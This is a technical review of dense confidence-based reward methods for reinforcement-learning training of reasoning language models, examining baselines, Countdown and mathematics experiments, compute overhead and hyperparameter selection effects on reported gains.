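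The limit works as a hidden length penalty, because an answer that is cut off before its final line counts as wrong. When correct answers of up to 8,000 tokens were cut to 4,000, about 29% failed the check. The rise in accuracy calls for some caution, because the evaluation stopped at 8,000 tokens, which favours shorter answers, and the checkpoint was chosen partly by its score on AIME 2024, where the gain was largest. Accuracy also became unstable later in training.

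Wang, Yu and colleagues tested three methods designed to control length on the same starting model, and none did better than the limit alone. LAPO averaged 53.3% with 4,127 tokens and ThinkPrune 53.4% with 4,004. Plain GRPO was slightly more accurate than both, with slightly shorter answers. L1-Max cut answers to 1,828 tokens but scored only 48.0%.

SHAPE and SPAE gave their baselines the same token limit as their own methods, so the limit alone does not explain why their methods produced shorter traces. But the length of a baseline's traces still depends heavily on that limit, which is unrelated to dense rewards. A tighter limit might have shortened the outcome-only answers as much as SHAPE did and removed the runaway ones.

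Wu and colleagues compare SPAE with two explicit length-penalty methods on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. LC-R1 halved the average answer to 4,598 tokens but lowered accuracy from 61.1% to 57.6%. DAST, which adapts the length to the difficulty of the problem, scored 60.3% with 9,088 tokens and so did not shorten answers. SPAE is clearly the best model of the three, but the comparison is of limited use. Wu and colleagues evaluated LC-R1 and DAST models that other teams had released, with different training data and goals. LC-R1's developers chose much stronger compression than SPAE's, so its results do not show how much accuracy a milder penalty would lose.

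Qu and colleagues trained a model with a length penalty on the same data as MRT, and it scored 4.2 points below plain GRPO. They report only one version of the penalty, and it may have been too strong. SHAPE's accuracy similarly collapsed when its discount was allowed to fall to 0.7.

The SPAE and SHAPE comparisons lack a control that adds a tuned length penalty to the same outcome-only training. For SPAE, this would mean training REINFORCE++ several times on the same problems with penalties of different strengths, choosing the run whose answers average about 6,800 tokens, and comparing its accuracy with SPAE's 63.9%. DAPO's original recipe includes a mild penalty for overlong answers, but Wu and colleagues do not list it among the features of their DAPO baseline. For SHAPE, the control would be R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B trained using GRPO with a penalty strong enough to shorten its answers to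 about 4,200 tokens.

Without its reward for changes in potential, SPAE matches the accuracy of REINFORCE++ with 15% fewer tokens, but it still needs forced answers at every step to decide where to reduce credit. If a plain length penalty did as well, shortening traces would not require measuring confidence, and the argument for SPAE would depend on its 1.5-point gain in accuracy.

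## Controlled experiments on number puzzles and filtered hard problems

The largest gain reported for any dense confidence reward comes from a number puzzle. Gai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a general-purpose model, once with outcome-only GRPO and once with progressive confidence shaping, which adds a bonus when confidence in the correct answer rises during a reasoning trace. On hard puzzles, the model reached 19.1% accuracy with outcome-only training and 61.1% with the bonus. The bonus raised accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points on competition mathematics, science questions and easier puzzles.

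### The Countdown experiment

In Countdown, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target, a puzzle often has several solutions. From 4, 5, 7 and 9, for example, the model can reach 24 as 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 or as 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. A program can check any expression instantly, but finding a correct one takes trial and error because most combinations miss the target.

The puzzles in both settings use four numbers. In the easy setting, the numbers go up to 10 and the target up to 50. In the hard setting, the numbers go up to 30 and the target up to 100. Gai and colleagues generated 327,680 training puzzles for each setting and sampled eight traces per puzzle.

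| Measure | Easy, GRPO | Easy, with shaping | Hard, GRPO | Hard, with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (pass@1) | 79.2% | 81.4% | 19.1% | 61.1% |
| Average confidence score | −0.276 | −0.444 | −0.018 | −0.298 |
| Traces with a reasoning flaw | 29.0% | 23.0% | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| Correct traces with a flaw | 11.2% | 3.1% | 23.5% | 9.2% |

The confidence score is the weighted sum that the method penalizes. It is zero when confidence stays flat and about −0.70 when confidence climbs steadily from 0 to 1.

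The bonus gives partial credit to some wrong traces and favours correct traces whose answer emerges gradually. To separate these effects, Gai and colleagues applied the shaping only to correct traces. Accuracy still rose by 24.0 points over GRPO, to about 43%, so partial credit for wrong traces cannot explain the whole gain. The other 18 points may come from partial credit or from chance differences between training runs.

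### Why the hard baseline is so low

With 128 attempts per puzzle, the GRPO model solved 24.0% of the hard puzzles at least once, only 4.9 points more than with a single attempt. The model trained with shaping rose from 61.1% with one attempt to 81.2% with 128. The GRPO model solved some puzzles nearly every time and the rest almost never, which suggests that training had narrowed its behaviour to a few patterns.

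Some narrowing is normal in outcome-only training. Zhou and Li (2026) measured it in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, using two Countdown runs on puzzles with three or four numbers. One run trained the same Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, an older method that relies on a critic, and the other trained the instruction-following version of that model with GRPO.

| Run and training step | pass@1 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
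|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1 | 50.0 | 59.6 |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5 | 37.6 | 38.5 |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1 | 63.3 | 75.0 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9 | 57.0 | 62.1 |

In both runs, single-attempt accuracy rose while the share of puzzles solved at least once fell. Zhou and Li traced most of the loss to the first move. The PPO model had almost stopped starting one type of solution but could still carry it out. When they supplied the opening number and operator, the model completed such solutions 21.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% without them.

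The hard baseline narrowed more than either of these runs. At the end of training, 64 attempts added 9 points in the PPO run and 14 in the GRPO run, while 128 attempts added 5 to the hard baseline. Its accuracy is also low compared with another GRPO run on the same starting model. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) reports a Countdown reward of 0.5747 after 250 steps, with accuracy counting for 0.9 of the reward and correct formatting for 0.1. This implies an accuracy of about 53% if formatting was perfect, and higher if it wasn't. The comparisons are rough because the puzzles in these studies differ in difficulty.

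A likely explanation is that the baseline had stopped reasoning. Elsewhere in their Countdown training, Gai and colleagues found that some checkpoints skip the working and output only an equation. In one example, the model's entire reasoning was a single false sum. The confidence scores suggest that something similar happened in the hard setting. If wrong traces contribute almost nothing to the average, the baseline's correct traces scored about −0.09 each, so the model could answer those puzzles nearly as well before its reasoning as after it. With shaping, correct traces scored about −0.49.

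On the hard setting, Gai and colleagues multiplied the bonus by 0.01, compared with 0.1 on the easy setting, to avoid penalizing the model too heavily early in training. The bonus could therefore change a trace's advantage by at most 0.009. In a group of eight with both right and wrong answers, the outcome advantage is at least 0.38 in size, about forty times as large. The bonus can have a noticeable effect only when all eight answers are right or all are wrong, and even then the effect is weak.

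A 42-point difference from such a small change suggests a tipping point, where slight differences in training determine whether the model keeps reasoning or starts guessing. If so, the random seed could also affect the outcome, and Gai and colleagues do not mention repeating any run with a different seed. They also report two different baseline figures. The main text gives 19.1%, but an appendix gives about 30% for GRPO in the same setting, which would reduce the gain to about 31 points.

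Several of the same researchers had already tried to prevent ordinary narrowing on Countdown in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). They rewarded correct answers to which the model assigned low probability, which improved pass@k by about 4% at every k. They counted an average of 15.7 different correct solutions per puzzle, compared with 3.7 for mathematics problems, and found that a plain bonus for more random output also helped on Countdown. The hard-setting experiment did not include such a bonus as a control. If a bonus for randomness, or simply for writing some reasoning, also prevented the collapse, the 42 points would be weak evidence for the effect of measuring confidence.

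A run with shaping avoided a failure that occurred in a run without it, but this doesn't show that shaping would add anything like 42 points to a baseline that trained normally. In the easy setting, where GRPO worked well, the gain was 2.2 points.

### Premature confidence and flawed reasoning

The case for the method depends on the link between flawed reasoning and early certainty, which Gai and colleagues call premature confidence. To detect it, they cut reasoning traces from two 32-billion-parameter models at eleven evenly spaced points and forced the model to answer at each one. They then calculated the rank correlation between the position in the trace and how often the forced answers matched the model's final answer. The correlation is 1 if agreement rises at every point and near 0 if it shows no trend. They classed traces with a correlation below 0.4 as prematurely confident.

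OpenAI's o3-mini looked for flaws by splitting each trace into single statements and comparing each one with the question and the earlier statements. On law-school admission questions, which require long chains of deduction, prematurely confident traces averaged 5.84 flaws, compared with 4.36 for the others. The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicted the reasoning. In one example, the model that produced the trace argued that the person in the question would like option D, then chose A. Its forced answers had been A at least 92% of the time from the first section onwards.

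Wrong answers tend to come with flawed reasoning, so the comparison among correct answers is more informative. With the cutoff at 0.5, 12.5% of prematurely confident correct traces on the commonsense test had a flaw, compared with 3.7% of other correct traces. These percentages are consistent with 4 of 32 traces and 5 of 135, so the evidence is thin. On graduate-level science, 71.4% of prematurely confident correct traces had a flaw at a cutoff of 0.4, compared with 56.8% of the others. The difference was smaller at a cutoff of 0.5, with rates of 64.5% and 61.0%.

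The classification also counts two different kinds of trace as having no trend, those in which agreement stays near 95% and those in which it wavers between 30% and 60% until the model finally picks an answer. In the second kind, the model is undecided and probably working on a hard question, where flaws are common anyway, so some of the link may come from indecision. Gai and colleagues repeated the analysis with the weighted sum used in training, but that measure also gives flat confidence the same score whether it is high or low.

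Other work suggests that early confidence is often harmless. *Chain-of-Probe* found that models often had their answer before they started reasoning, and that this was related to how simple the question was. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2026) observed that correct traces often reach a confident answer early, while wrong ones run long without making progress. An early answer could be a sign of an easy question or an efficient solution. SPAE, the method of Wu and colleagues, discourages further checking once the model has found the right answer.

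Training experiments can test the link more directly, but the headline result on hard Countdown, a drop in flawed traces from 93.5% with GRPO to 45.5% with shaping, mostly reflects the accuracy gain. This is because a program marks any trace with a wrong final expression as critically flawed before o3-mini reads it. The reported percentages are consistent with samples of 200 traces per model, with 17 correct for GRPO and 120 correct with shaping. (Seventeen out of 200 is 8.5%, a third figure for the accuracy of the hard baseline.) If so, flawed traces fell by 96, from 187 to 91, while wrong answers fell by 103, from 183 to 80. Among correct traces, 4 of 17 were flawed with GRPO and 11 of 120 with shaping, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

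The easy setting provides better evidence. The percentages are consistent with flawed traces in 18 of 160 correct solutions for GRPO and 5 of 159 with shaping. The two models solved almost the same number of puzzles in this sample, so the accuracy gain cannot explain the difference. Shaping seems to make correct Countdown solutions cleaner, even where it hardly improves accuracy.

### Filtered mathematics problems

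For mathematics, Gai and colleagues kept only the DAPO project's problems that the untrained model solved less than 40% of the time. They trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters for 1,100 steps, with responses of up to 2,048 tokens. They scored the probability of the correct answer directly instead of sampling forced answers.

On 500 problems held out from the filtered set, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 32.2% with GRPO and 35.1% with shaping. With 512 attempts per problem, the GRPO model solved 59.1% and the model trained with shaping solved 61.3%. The model trained with shaping needed about half as many attempts to match the GRPO model, solving 45.2% with 8 attempts compared with 44.9% with 16. This is the best-supported of the mathematics results because the test is fairly large and the gain persists from 1 attempt to 512. The gain is about the same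 size as PACR's average gains over Dr. GRPO.

Filtering also puts plain GRPO at a disadvantage, because more groups contain only wrong answers, and only the shaping term provides a signal in those groups. As in the PACR experiments, there is no comparison with DAPO's sampling rule, which would have been a natural baseline because the training problems come from DAPO.

Gai and colleagues tested the 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025 and the February 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), each with 30 problems. With 64 attempts per problem, the share solved at least once rose from 36.7% to 43.3% on AIME and from 10.0% to 16.7% on HMMT. Each gain is two problems, from 11 to 13 on AIME and from 3 to 5 on HMMT. One lucky answer is enough for a problem to count as solved, so chance could easily account for either gain. They also used HMMT to choose the checkpoint to evaluate, step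 700, so HMMT is not an independent test of that model.

Another test measured how often the 7-billion-parameter models acknowledged misleading hints, such as a wrong answer attributed to a professor. Each question included a hint, and a program flagged traces containing phrases that acknowledged it. Shaping raised the share of flagged traces from 15.2% to 22.2% on AIME problems and from 5.4% to 8.2% on GSM-Hard, a set of arithmetic word problems with large numbers. In a manual check of 50 flagged traces, more than 95% did acknowledge the hint. The check did not measure how many acknowledgements the program missed, and differences in wording between the models could affect the result.

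### Science questions

The science experiments used multiple-choice questions and three sizes of Qwen3. Gai and colleagues call the test SciQA and cite the ScienceQA benchmark, but their appendix lists a different dataset, SciKnowEval. One type of question requires calculating a molecule's molar mass from its written structure.

| Model | GRPO | With shaping | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.5 | 72.6 | 4.1 |
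| Qwen3-4B | 73.9 | 76.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.7 | 77.5 | 5.8 |

After GRPO training, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 2.2 points below the 4-billion one. A larger model from the same family would normally do better, so the 8-billion baseline may have trained poorly. If it had matched the smaller model, its gain from shaping would have been 3.6 points instead of 5.8. The models may also differ in more than size, because the appendix lists the 4-billion model as Qwen3-4B-Base, a version without instruction training, and the other two without the "Base" label.

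On the smallest model, the share of traces with a flaw fell from 71.0% to 59.0%. Among correct answers it fell further, from 58.3% to 43.4%, so higher accuracy alone does not explain the improvement in reasoning. Gai and colleagues also report that their method beat SELF, another method for hard reasoning problems, by 10.5 points on this model. This comparison adds little because SELF scored 62.1%, 6.4 points below plain GRPO.

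Gai and colleagues state that one set of checkpoint weights worked everywhere without tuning, but the shaping weight, which sets the overall strength of the bonus, varied across the experiments. It ranged from 0.01 to 1.0, with hard Countdown and the smaller mathematics model at the two extremes. The appendices also give two values for the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, 0.5 in the training details and 1.0 in the description of the hint test, which supposedly used the same checkpoint.

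### Where the gains arise

Gai and colleagues explain the uneven gains with two quantities. Reasoning utility is how much accuracy a model gains by working towards its answer instead of committing early. They estimated it by comparing the accuracy of two models, one trained with a shaping weight of +1.0 and the other with −1.0, which rewards early commitment. Reasoning accessibility is how readily the model produces traces with rising confidence. They estimated it from the confidence score of an early checkpoint.

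On this account, outcome-only training can reinforce real reasoning only if the model sometimes produces it. On hard problems the model rarely does, so training reinforces lucky early guesses, even though reasoning would work better. Shaping helps most on these problems because it rewards the few traces in which confidence rises. Gai and colleagues make a similar argument about model size, since larger untrained models committed to answers earlier on science questions.

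They tested the account on four Countdown tasks, and one comparison supported the role of accessibility while another supported the role of utility. The two three-number tasks had similar utility, and the one with higher accessibility ended up with less premature confidence after training. The easy and hard four-number tasks had similar accessibility, and the easy one, which had higher utility, ended up with less premature confidence.

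The second comparison undercuts the explanation of the main result. Gai and colleagues attribute the larger gain on hard Countdown to low accessibility, but they measured almost the same accessibility on the easy and hard tasks. The tasks differ instead in utility, which is lower on the hard one. Reasoning therefore made less difference to accuracy on the hard task, even though encouraging it helped far more there. This discrepancy may arise partly because they estimated utility with a shaping weight a hundred times as large as the one that produced the 42-point gain.

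The size of the gains also fits a simpler explanation, that shaping helps most where outcome-only training has gone wrong. The two largest gains came on hard Countdown, where the baseline had apparently stopped reasoning, and on the 8-billion-parameter science model, whose baseline fell below that of a smaller model. The other gains in single-attempt accuracy were between 2.2 and 4.1 points. Repeating the two weak baselines with several seeds would help decide between the explanations. If some of those runs trained normally and the large gains disappeared, task difficulty and model size would matter much less than Gai and colleagues suggest.

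## Learning speed and the cost of measuring confidence

A dense reward that adds little to final accuracy could still be useful if it lets a model learn faster, because developers could stop training sooner. PACR, GRPO-VPS and SPAE all claim faster learning. But measuring confidence takes computation that outcome-only training doesn't need, so a method can reach a given accuracy in fewer training steps and still take more time.

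### Steps and hours

The sample-efficiency ratio compares how many training steps two methods need to reach the same accuracy:

ratio = baseline's steps to the target ÷ dense method's steps to the target.

To convert this into a speed-up in time, divide it by the relative cost of a step. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Outcome-only | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to reach 70% accuracy | 200 | 160 |
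| Minutes per step | 3 | 4 |
| Hours to reach 70% accuracy | 10.0 | 10.7 |

The dense method learns 1.25 times as fast per step as outcome-only training, but each of its steps takes 1.33 times as long. It therefore learns only about 0.94 times as fast per hour (1.25/1.33).

Published ratios for mathematics can be small enough for the overhead per step to matter. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a ratio of about 1.1 for training Qwen3-8B on MATH with GRPO, and about 1.8 for a robot-control task with a different algorithm. Its dense reward is a language model verifier's score, so these figures don't directly measure the effect of rewarding intermediate confidence. Still, with a ratio of 1.1, any overhead above 10% per step cancels the saving in time.

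The ratio also depends on the target. In the PACR experiments, the version with conventional scaling learned faster at first but levelled off at a lower accuracy than the version with min-max scaling. It would therefore look more efficient at a low target, but it has no ratio for a target above its plateau because it never gets that high. Near a plateau, small differences in accuracy correspond to large differences in steps. If accuracy is rising by 0.01 points per step, a chance difference of half a point in one evaluation looks like a lead of 50 steps.

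Ratios from different studies are hard to compare because a step can mean different amounts of work. Wang and colleagues use a batch of 512 in mini-batches of 128, which gives four updates per round of sampling. Wu and colleagues use a batch of 640 in mini-batches of 32, which gives 20. Methods with DAPO's sampling rule also generate some groups of answers that they then discard, which adds to wall-clock time but not to the step count.

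### The published learning curves

| Method | Horizontal axis | Accuracy plotted | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACR | Training steps | Average accuracy, 1.5-billion-parameter model | Three |
| GRPO-VPS | Training steps | MATH | Not stated |
| SPAE | Hours of training | AIME 2024 | Not stated |

On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, both versions of PACR improved faster than Dr. GRPO, especially early in training, and finished higher. Yoon and colleagues state that all their experiments average three runs with different random seeds, so this learning curve should be less sensitive to luck in training than the other two. Their plot of the rate of improvement shows the slope of the same curve, so it adds no separate evidence. In the abstract, they describe PACR as needing "fewer trajectories". Both methods sample eight answers per question, so the number of trajectories is proportional to the number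 of training steps, and neither count includes the computation needed to score the known answer inside each trace.

GRPO-VPS gained accuracy on MATH in fewer steps than GRPO, and Wang and colleagues observed steadier updates. MATH is a large test, so random variation in the evaluation should have little effect on the accuracy curve. Random variation between training runs is harder to rule out, because Wang and colleagues do not mention repeating the runs.

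The GRPO-VPS paper makes one comparison at equal training time, but only between versions of its own method. The versions differ in the average number of uncertain tokens per segment, and four worked best. With two, the trainer measures confidence about twice as often, and the paper reports a "prohibitive computational overhead" that slowed learning. The time spent measuring confidence can therefore matter even for a method that generates no extra text. The plot has no curve for plain GRPO, so it doesn't show whether the best version of GRPO-VPS also learns faster per hour than outcome-only training.

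SPAE has the most direct evidence. Wu and colleagues plot accuracy against cumulative hours, including time spent on forced answers, and SPAE reached higher accuracy than the outcome-only baselines in the same time. The plot covers only AIME 2024, and SPAE's final lead over DAPO was much smaller on the largest tests, so curves for those tests would be much closer together and might cross. Wu and colleagues also trained every version of the model for 640 steps. If step times differed, the runs ended at different hours, and the comparison is fair only until the shorter run stopped.

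### What each method has to compute

A language model can process existing text in parallel, but it generates new text one token at a time. Scoring a known answer is therefore much faster than sampling a forced answer of the same length. Software can also store the model's intermediate results for a trace, so measuring confidence late in the trace doesn't require reprocessing the earlier text.

**GRPO-VPS** scores the known answer at each segment boundary. Wang and colleagues describe this as a single pass through the model per trace, but their pseudocode scores each boundary separately. Both descriptions can be correct if the software reads the trace once and attaches a copy of the answer at every boundary. Otherwise, the model would have to reread the trace from the start up to each boundary. With M equal segments, it would read (M + 1)/2 times the length of the trace in total, or 3.5 times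 for six segments and 15.5 times for thirty.

It is unclear which of these segment counts is more realistic. Wang and colleagues list a threshold of 0.95 for uncertain tokens. If this means the most uncertain 5% of tokens, a 2,400-token trace has 120 uncertain tokens and, at four per segment, 30 segments. But in another experiment they describe six segments as more than their method effectively uses.

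**PACR** also scores the known answer, but after every line or sentence, so it usually needs many more confidence measurements. Yoon and colleagues do not report training times.

After every step, **SPAE** samples five continuations of up to 10 tokens each and scores the known answer. A step ends at a full stop followed by a blank line. The sampling adds at most 50 generated tokens per step, an overhead of up to 25% if steps average 200 tokens and up to 100% if they average 50.

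SPAE might work with fewer continuations. Wu and colleagues measured how much certainty varied between continuations sampled at the same point. In the middle of traces, where the variation was largest, the average variance was 0.004, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.06. Averaging five continuations reduces this to about 0.03. A single continuation would save four fifths of the sampling, and jumps in certainty of several tenths would still stand out, although smaller changes would be harder to detect. The formula for correctness does not depend on the sampled continuations at all, so by that formula one scoring per step is enough. (Wu and colleagues nevertheless report some variation in correctness between samples, so their software may not follow the formula exactly.)

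Progressive confidence shaping takes much more compute on Countdown than on mathematics and science questions. A Countdown puzzle can have several correct solutions, and scoring one known answer would miss the others, so Gai and colleagues sample ten forced answers at each of six points in a trace. That makes 60 forced answers per trace and 480 per puzzle, so one pass through their training puzzles would require about 157 million. For mathematics and science questions, they score the known answer at the six points without sampling any forced answers.

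On hard Countdown, the baseline probably used much less computation per step, because it needed no forced answers and had apparently stopped reasoning, which would have made its traces short. With the same total computation, it could have trained for many more steps. That might not have helped, because a model that has stopped reasoning may not start again.

SHAPE samples eight forced answers of at most 16 tokens at each boundary and stores intermediate results to avoid rereading the trace. Ai and colleagues report that training with SHAPE takes 1.17 times the resources with eight segments as with one. The single-segment version still includes some measurement of confidence, so 1.17 is not the overhead relative to plain GRPO.

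The overhead relative to GRPO can be estimated, because Ai and colleagues also report that cost grows linearly with the number of segments. Let a be the cost without any segments and b the cost of each one. Then

(a + 8b)/(a + b) = 1.17, so b ≈ 0.025a.

Training with eight segments would then use about 1.20 times the resources of training with none. At 16 segments, which Ai and colleagues used for Qwen3-4B, the same line gives 1.40, though that model's longer traces would make the relative overhead smaller. The estimate assumes that SHAPE without segments uses the same resources as GRPO and that the number of segments doesn't affect trace length. If more segments shortened the traces, the figure of 1.17 already includes part of that saving.

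### One trace worked through

The table uses an invented trace of 4,000 tokens, with 50 paragraphs and 160 sentences. SPAE measures confidence after each paragraph and PACR after each sentence, while GRPO-VPS and SHAPE divide the trace into eight segments. The table counts every forced answer at its maximum length and uses 16 tokens for progressive shaping as well.

| Method | Scorings of the known answer | Forced answers | Extra tokens generated |
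|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO-VPS | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| PACR | 161 | 0 | 0 |
| Progressive shaping, mathematics version | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Progressive shaping, Countdown version | 0 | 60 | 960 |
| SHAPE | 0 | 64 | 1,024 |
| SPAE | 50 | 250 | 2,500 |

At equal trace length, SHAPE generates up to 26% more tokens than outcome-only training, and SPAE up to 63% more. But both methods also shorten the traces. On the smallest model, SHAPE's traces ended up 32% shorter than GRPO's. A 4,000-token trace would shrink to 2,720 tokens, or 3,744 with the forced answers used to measure confidence. By the end of training, SHAPE could therefore generate 6% fewer tokens per trace than GRPO, even counting the forced answers.

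SPAE's traces were 17% shorter than DAPO's on the 7-billion-parameter model. The example trace would shrink to 3,320 tokens, with about 42 paragraphs and 2,075 extra tokens. The total would be 5,395 tokens, still 35% more than DAPO generates. However, the answers to SPAE's training problems are all whole numbers, so many continuations may stop well before the 10-token limit. If they average four tokens, the total drops to 4,150, or 4% more than DAPO. SPAE's lead per hour is then plausible, because the method would need only a slight advantage per step to make up the difference.

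Forced answers make up a smaller share of a training step's computation than of the generated text, because the trainer updates the model on every token of the trace but not on the forced answers. Shorter traces therefore save computation during both generation and the update.

Dense methods save time through shorter traces only as training proceeds. At the first step, all methods start from the same model and produce traces of the same length, so a dense method has the full overhead of measuring confidence and no saving to offset it. The early part of a learning curve, where PACR's advantage was largest, is therefore a poor guide to learning speed measured in hours.

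Sampling time can also fall by less than average length does. If each round of sampling waits for its longest trace, shortening the others saves little time. SPAE mainly shortened correct answers, and its wrong answers on AIME were about as long as those of DAPO and REINFORCE++. SHAPE has an advantage over SPAE here because it also removed most of the runaway answers.

Ai and colleagues instead defend SHAPE's overhead by arguing that training happens once, while the model saves tokens each time someone uses it. Their settings imply about 369,000 training traces if the batch size of 128 counts questions. At 1,024 extra tokens per trace, the forced answers add at most 377 million tokens. SHAPE's answers on the benchmarks were 1,946 tokens shorter than GRPO's on average, so the model would save that many tokens after about 190,000 answers of similar length. The argument holds for any widely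 used model, unless outcome-only training with a suitable length penalty could achieve the same saving.

### Matching the computation

A compute-matched test would give the outcome-only baseline the extra compute that the dense method uses to measure confidence. The baseline could use it for more training steps or more answers per question. With SHAPE's estimated overhead of 20%, a baseline for its 360-step runs could either train for 432 steps or sample nine or ten answers per question instead of eight.

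Sampling more answers per question would address one of the problems that dense rewards are supposed to solve. On a question that a model solves 5% of the time, sampling ten answers instead of eight would lower the share of all-wrong groups, which provide no learning signal for GRPO, from 66% to 60%. Using SPAE's maximum overhead in the worked example to generate more answers would allow 13 per question and lower the share to 51%, although the actual number of answers would be somewhat smaller because the trainer also has to update the model on the additional ones. Part of a dense method's advantage on hard questions could disappear against a baseline that samples more answers.

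The test should record both hours and generated tokens, because hours depend on how well the researchers have optimized their software, and a count of generated tokens leaves out the compute used for PACR's 161 scorings. Researchers should also choose the target accuracy in advance and repeat the training with several seeds. Otherwise, they could pick the point on a noisy curve where their method's lead looks largest.

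Researchers compared training methods by wall-clock time before dense confidence rewards were introduced. In *VinePPO* (2024), Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced PPO's critic with continuations that the model samples from intermediate points in its answer. Each training step took longer, but they reported that the method surpassed PPO's accuracy in less time. PPO is an easier baseline to beat on time than GRPO, because PPO must also train and run a critic.

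Researchers then looked for measurements that need less compute. Ai and colleagues say that continuations take a lot of compute in both VinePPO and Segment Policy Optimization, a later method that divides answers into segments. SHAPE and GRPO-VPS both adapt the later method's way of choosing segment boundaries, but SHAPE replaces the continuations with short forced answers, and GRPO-VPS only scores the known answer. These changes make a saving in training hours more likely, but neither study reports how long plain GRPO took. The SPAE plot includes outcome-only baselines, but it doesn't test whether DAPO would do better with more answers per question.

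The dense method of Singh and colleagues lost its early lead in a compute-matched comparison. It measured progress with full continuations, which made up 91% of all generated tokens, so each training trace required about 11 times as many tokens as in outcome-only training. A dense reward would have to speed up learning greatly to make up for that. SPAE and SHAPE use forced answers instead, and in the worked example they need at most 1.6 and 1.3 times as many tokens as outcome-only training, respectively. The result therefore does not show that such methods would lose the same test.

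## Baseline strength and tuning effort

A dense confidence reward has settings that outcome-only training lacks, such as the weight of the reward. Researchers usually try several values and report the best result, but give the baseline only one attempt. Most reported accuracy gains are between one and three points, small enough for this difference in tuning effort to matter.

### What each study tuned

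| Method | Settings tried for the dense reward | Scores behind the choice | Search reported for the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACR | Five values of one weight, four of another | Not stated | None |
| GRPO-VPS | Eight values of one weight, including zero | MATH test accuracy, apparently | None |
| SPAE | Three values of each of two weights | Six test benchmarks, apparently | None |

PACR multiplies the outcome advantage by one weight and the dense advantage by another. Yoon and colleagues tried five values for the outcome weight (1, 0.99, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5) and four for the dense weight (0.01, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5), which makes 20 pairs if they ran every combination. Many of these pairs amount to nearly the same method, because PACR's optimizer, AdamW, largely cancels any change that multiplies every advantage by the same number. The result therefore depends mainly on the ratio of the dense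 weight to the outcome weight. That ratio is 0.11 for the chosen pair, 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.10 for weights of 1 and 0.1.

For GRPO-VPS, accuracy ranges from 68.8% at a weight of zero to 72.2% at the best weight, 1.2. These figures match the MATH test scores in the main results for GRPO and GRPO-VPS on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so Wang and colleagues seem to have compared the weights on the same test they used for their main results. They also compared segment sizes on MATH evaluation problems.

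Wu and colleagues compared SPAE's weights on the same six benchmarks as their main results and mention no separate validation set. They may have picked the weights by test score, or they may have settled on 0.5 first and run the other values afterwards as a check. Both possibilities also apply to GRPO-VPS.

None of the three studies reports a search over the baseline's learning rate, clipping limits or group size. All three use a learning rate of one millionth and eight answers per question, but their batch sizes differ (128, 512 and 640). The shared learning rate looks more like convention than tuning. Wang and colleagues list an upper clipping limit of 0.27 for GRPO-VPS, above the traditional 0.2. They don't state whether plain GRPO used the same limit. If it didn't, some of GRPO-VPS's gain could come from the higher limit.

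### How much selection can add by chance

Suppose a weight has no effect, and each setting's score contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point. The best of eight settings will still look about 1.4 points better than the average setting, and the best of twenty about 1.9 points better.

In practice the errors are partly shared. Every setting starts from the same model and answers the same test questions, so a test that happens to suit the model raises all the scores together. Only the part of the error that differs between settings can make one of them win. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two settings and σ is their standard deviation, then

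expected advantage of the best of n = σ × √(1 − ρ) × e_n,

where e_n is the average maximum of n independent standard normal values.

| Settings tried | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Independent errors, three runs averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.01 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.32 | 1.08 |

Real differences between settings reduce the effect further. If half the settings are clearly bad, only the other half are competing for first place.

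Yoon and colleagues used one pair of weights for all three models, which also limits how much selection could inflate the scores. If they chose the pair with the best average over the three models, and each model's score had an error of one point, choosing the best of twenty pairs would inflate each model's score by about 1.87/√3 ≈ 1.1 points. Averaging three training runs per setting would lower this to 0.6. PACR's average gains were 2.5 to 3.0 points, so selection could explain part of them but probably not all. If they chose the pair using only one model, selection could inflate that model's gain by more but would not affect the other two.

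### Reading the sweeps

The GRPO-VPS sweep looks much more orderly than chance would produce.

| Weight | MATH accuracy | Gain over a weight of zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.8 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 70.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.4 | 70.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 71.7 | 2.9 |
| 1.0 | 72.0 | 3.2 |
| 1.2 | 72.2 | 3.4 |
| 1.4 | 71.9 | 3.1 |
| 1.6 | 69.7 | 0.9 |

As the weight increases, accuracy rises to a single peak and then falls. If the weight made no difference, the eight scores would be in random order, and only 128 of the 40,320 possible orders (about one in 315) have a single peak. Choosing 1.2 also adds little to the score, because the neighbouring weights score almost the same. The average over the seven nonzero weights is 71.1%, which is 2.3 points above the score at a weight of zero.

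The score for a weight of zero is more doubtful. GRPO-VPS doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so setting its weight to zero should give GRPO without that division. But the listed score is identical to that of plain GRPO, which does divide, so Wang and colleagues may have copied it from their main results. Dr. GRPO, which also omits the division, scored 70.5%. Compared with that score, the best weight adds 1.7 points and the average weight adds 0.6.

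Wang and colleagues used the same weight of 1.2 on the other two models, where GRPO-VPS beat GRPO on MATH by 0.2 and 0.6 points. The 3.4-point gain occurred on the one model and test that the sweep apparently used. However, the same model gained 2.1 points on OlympiadBench, which the sweep did not use.

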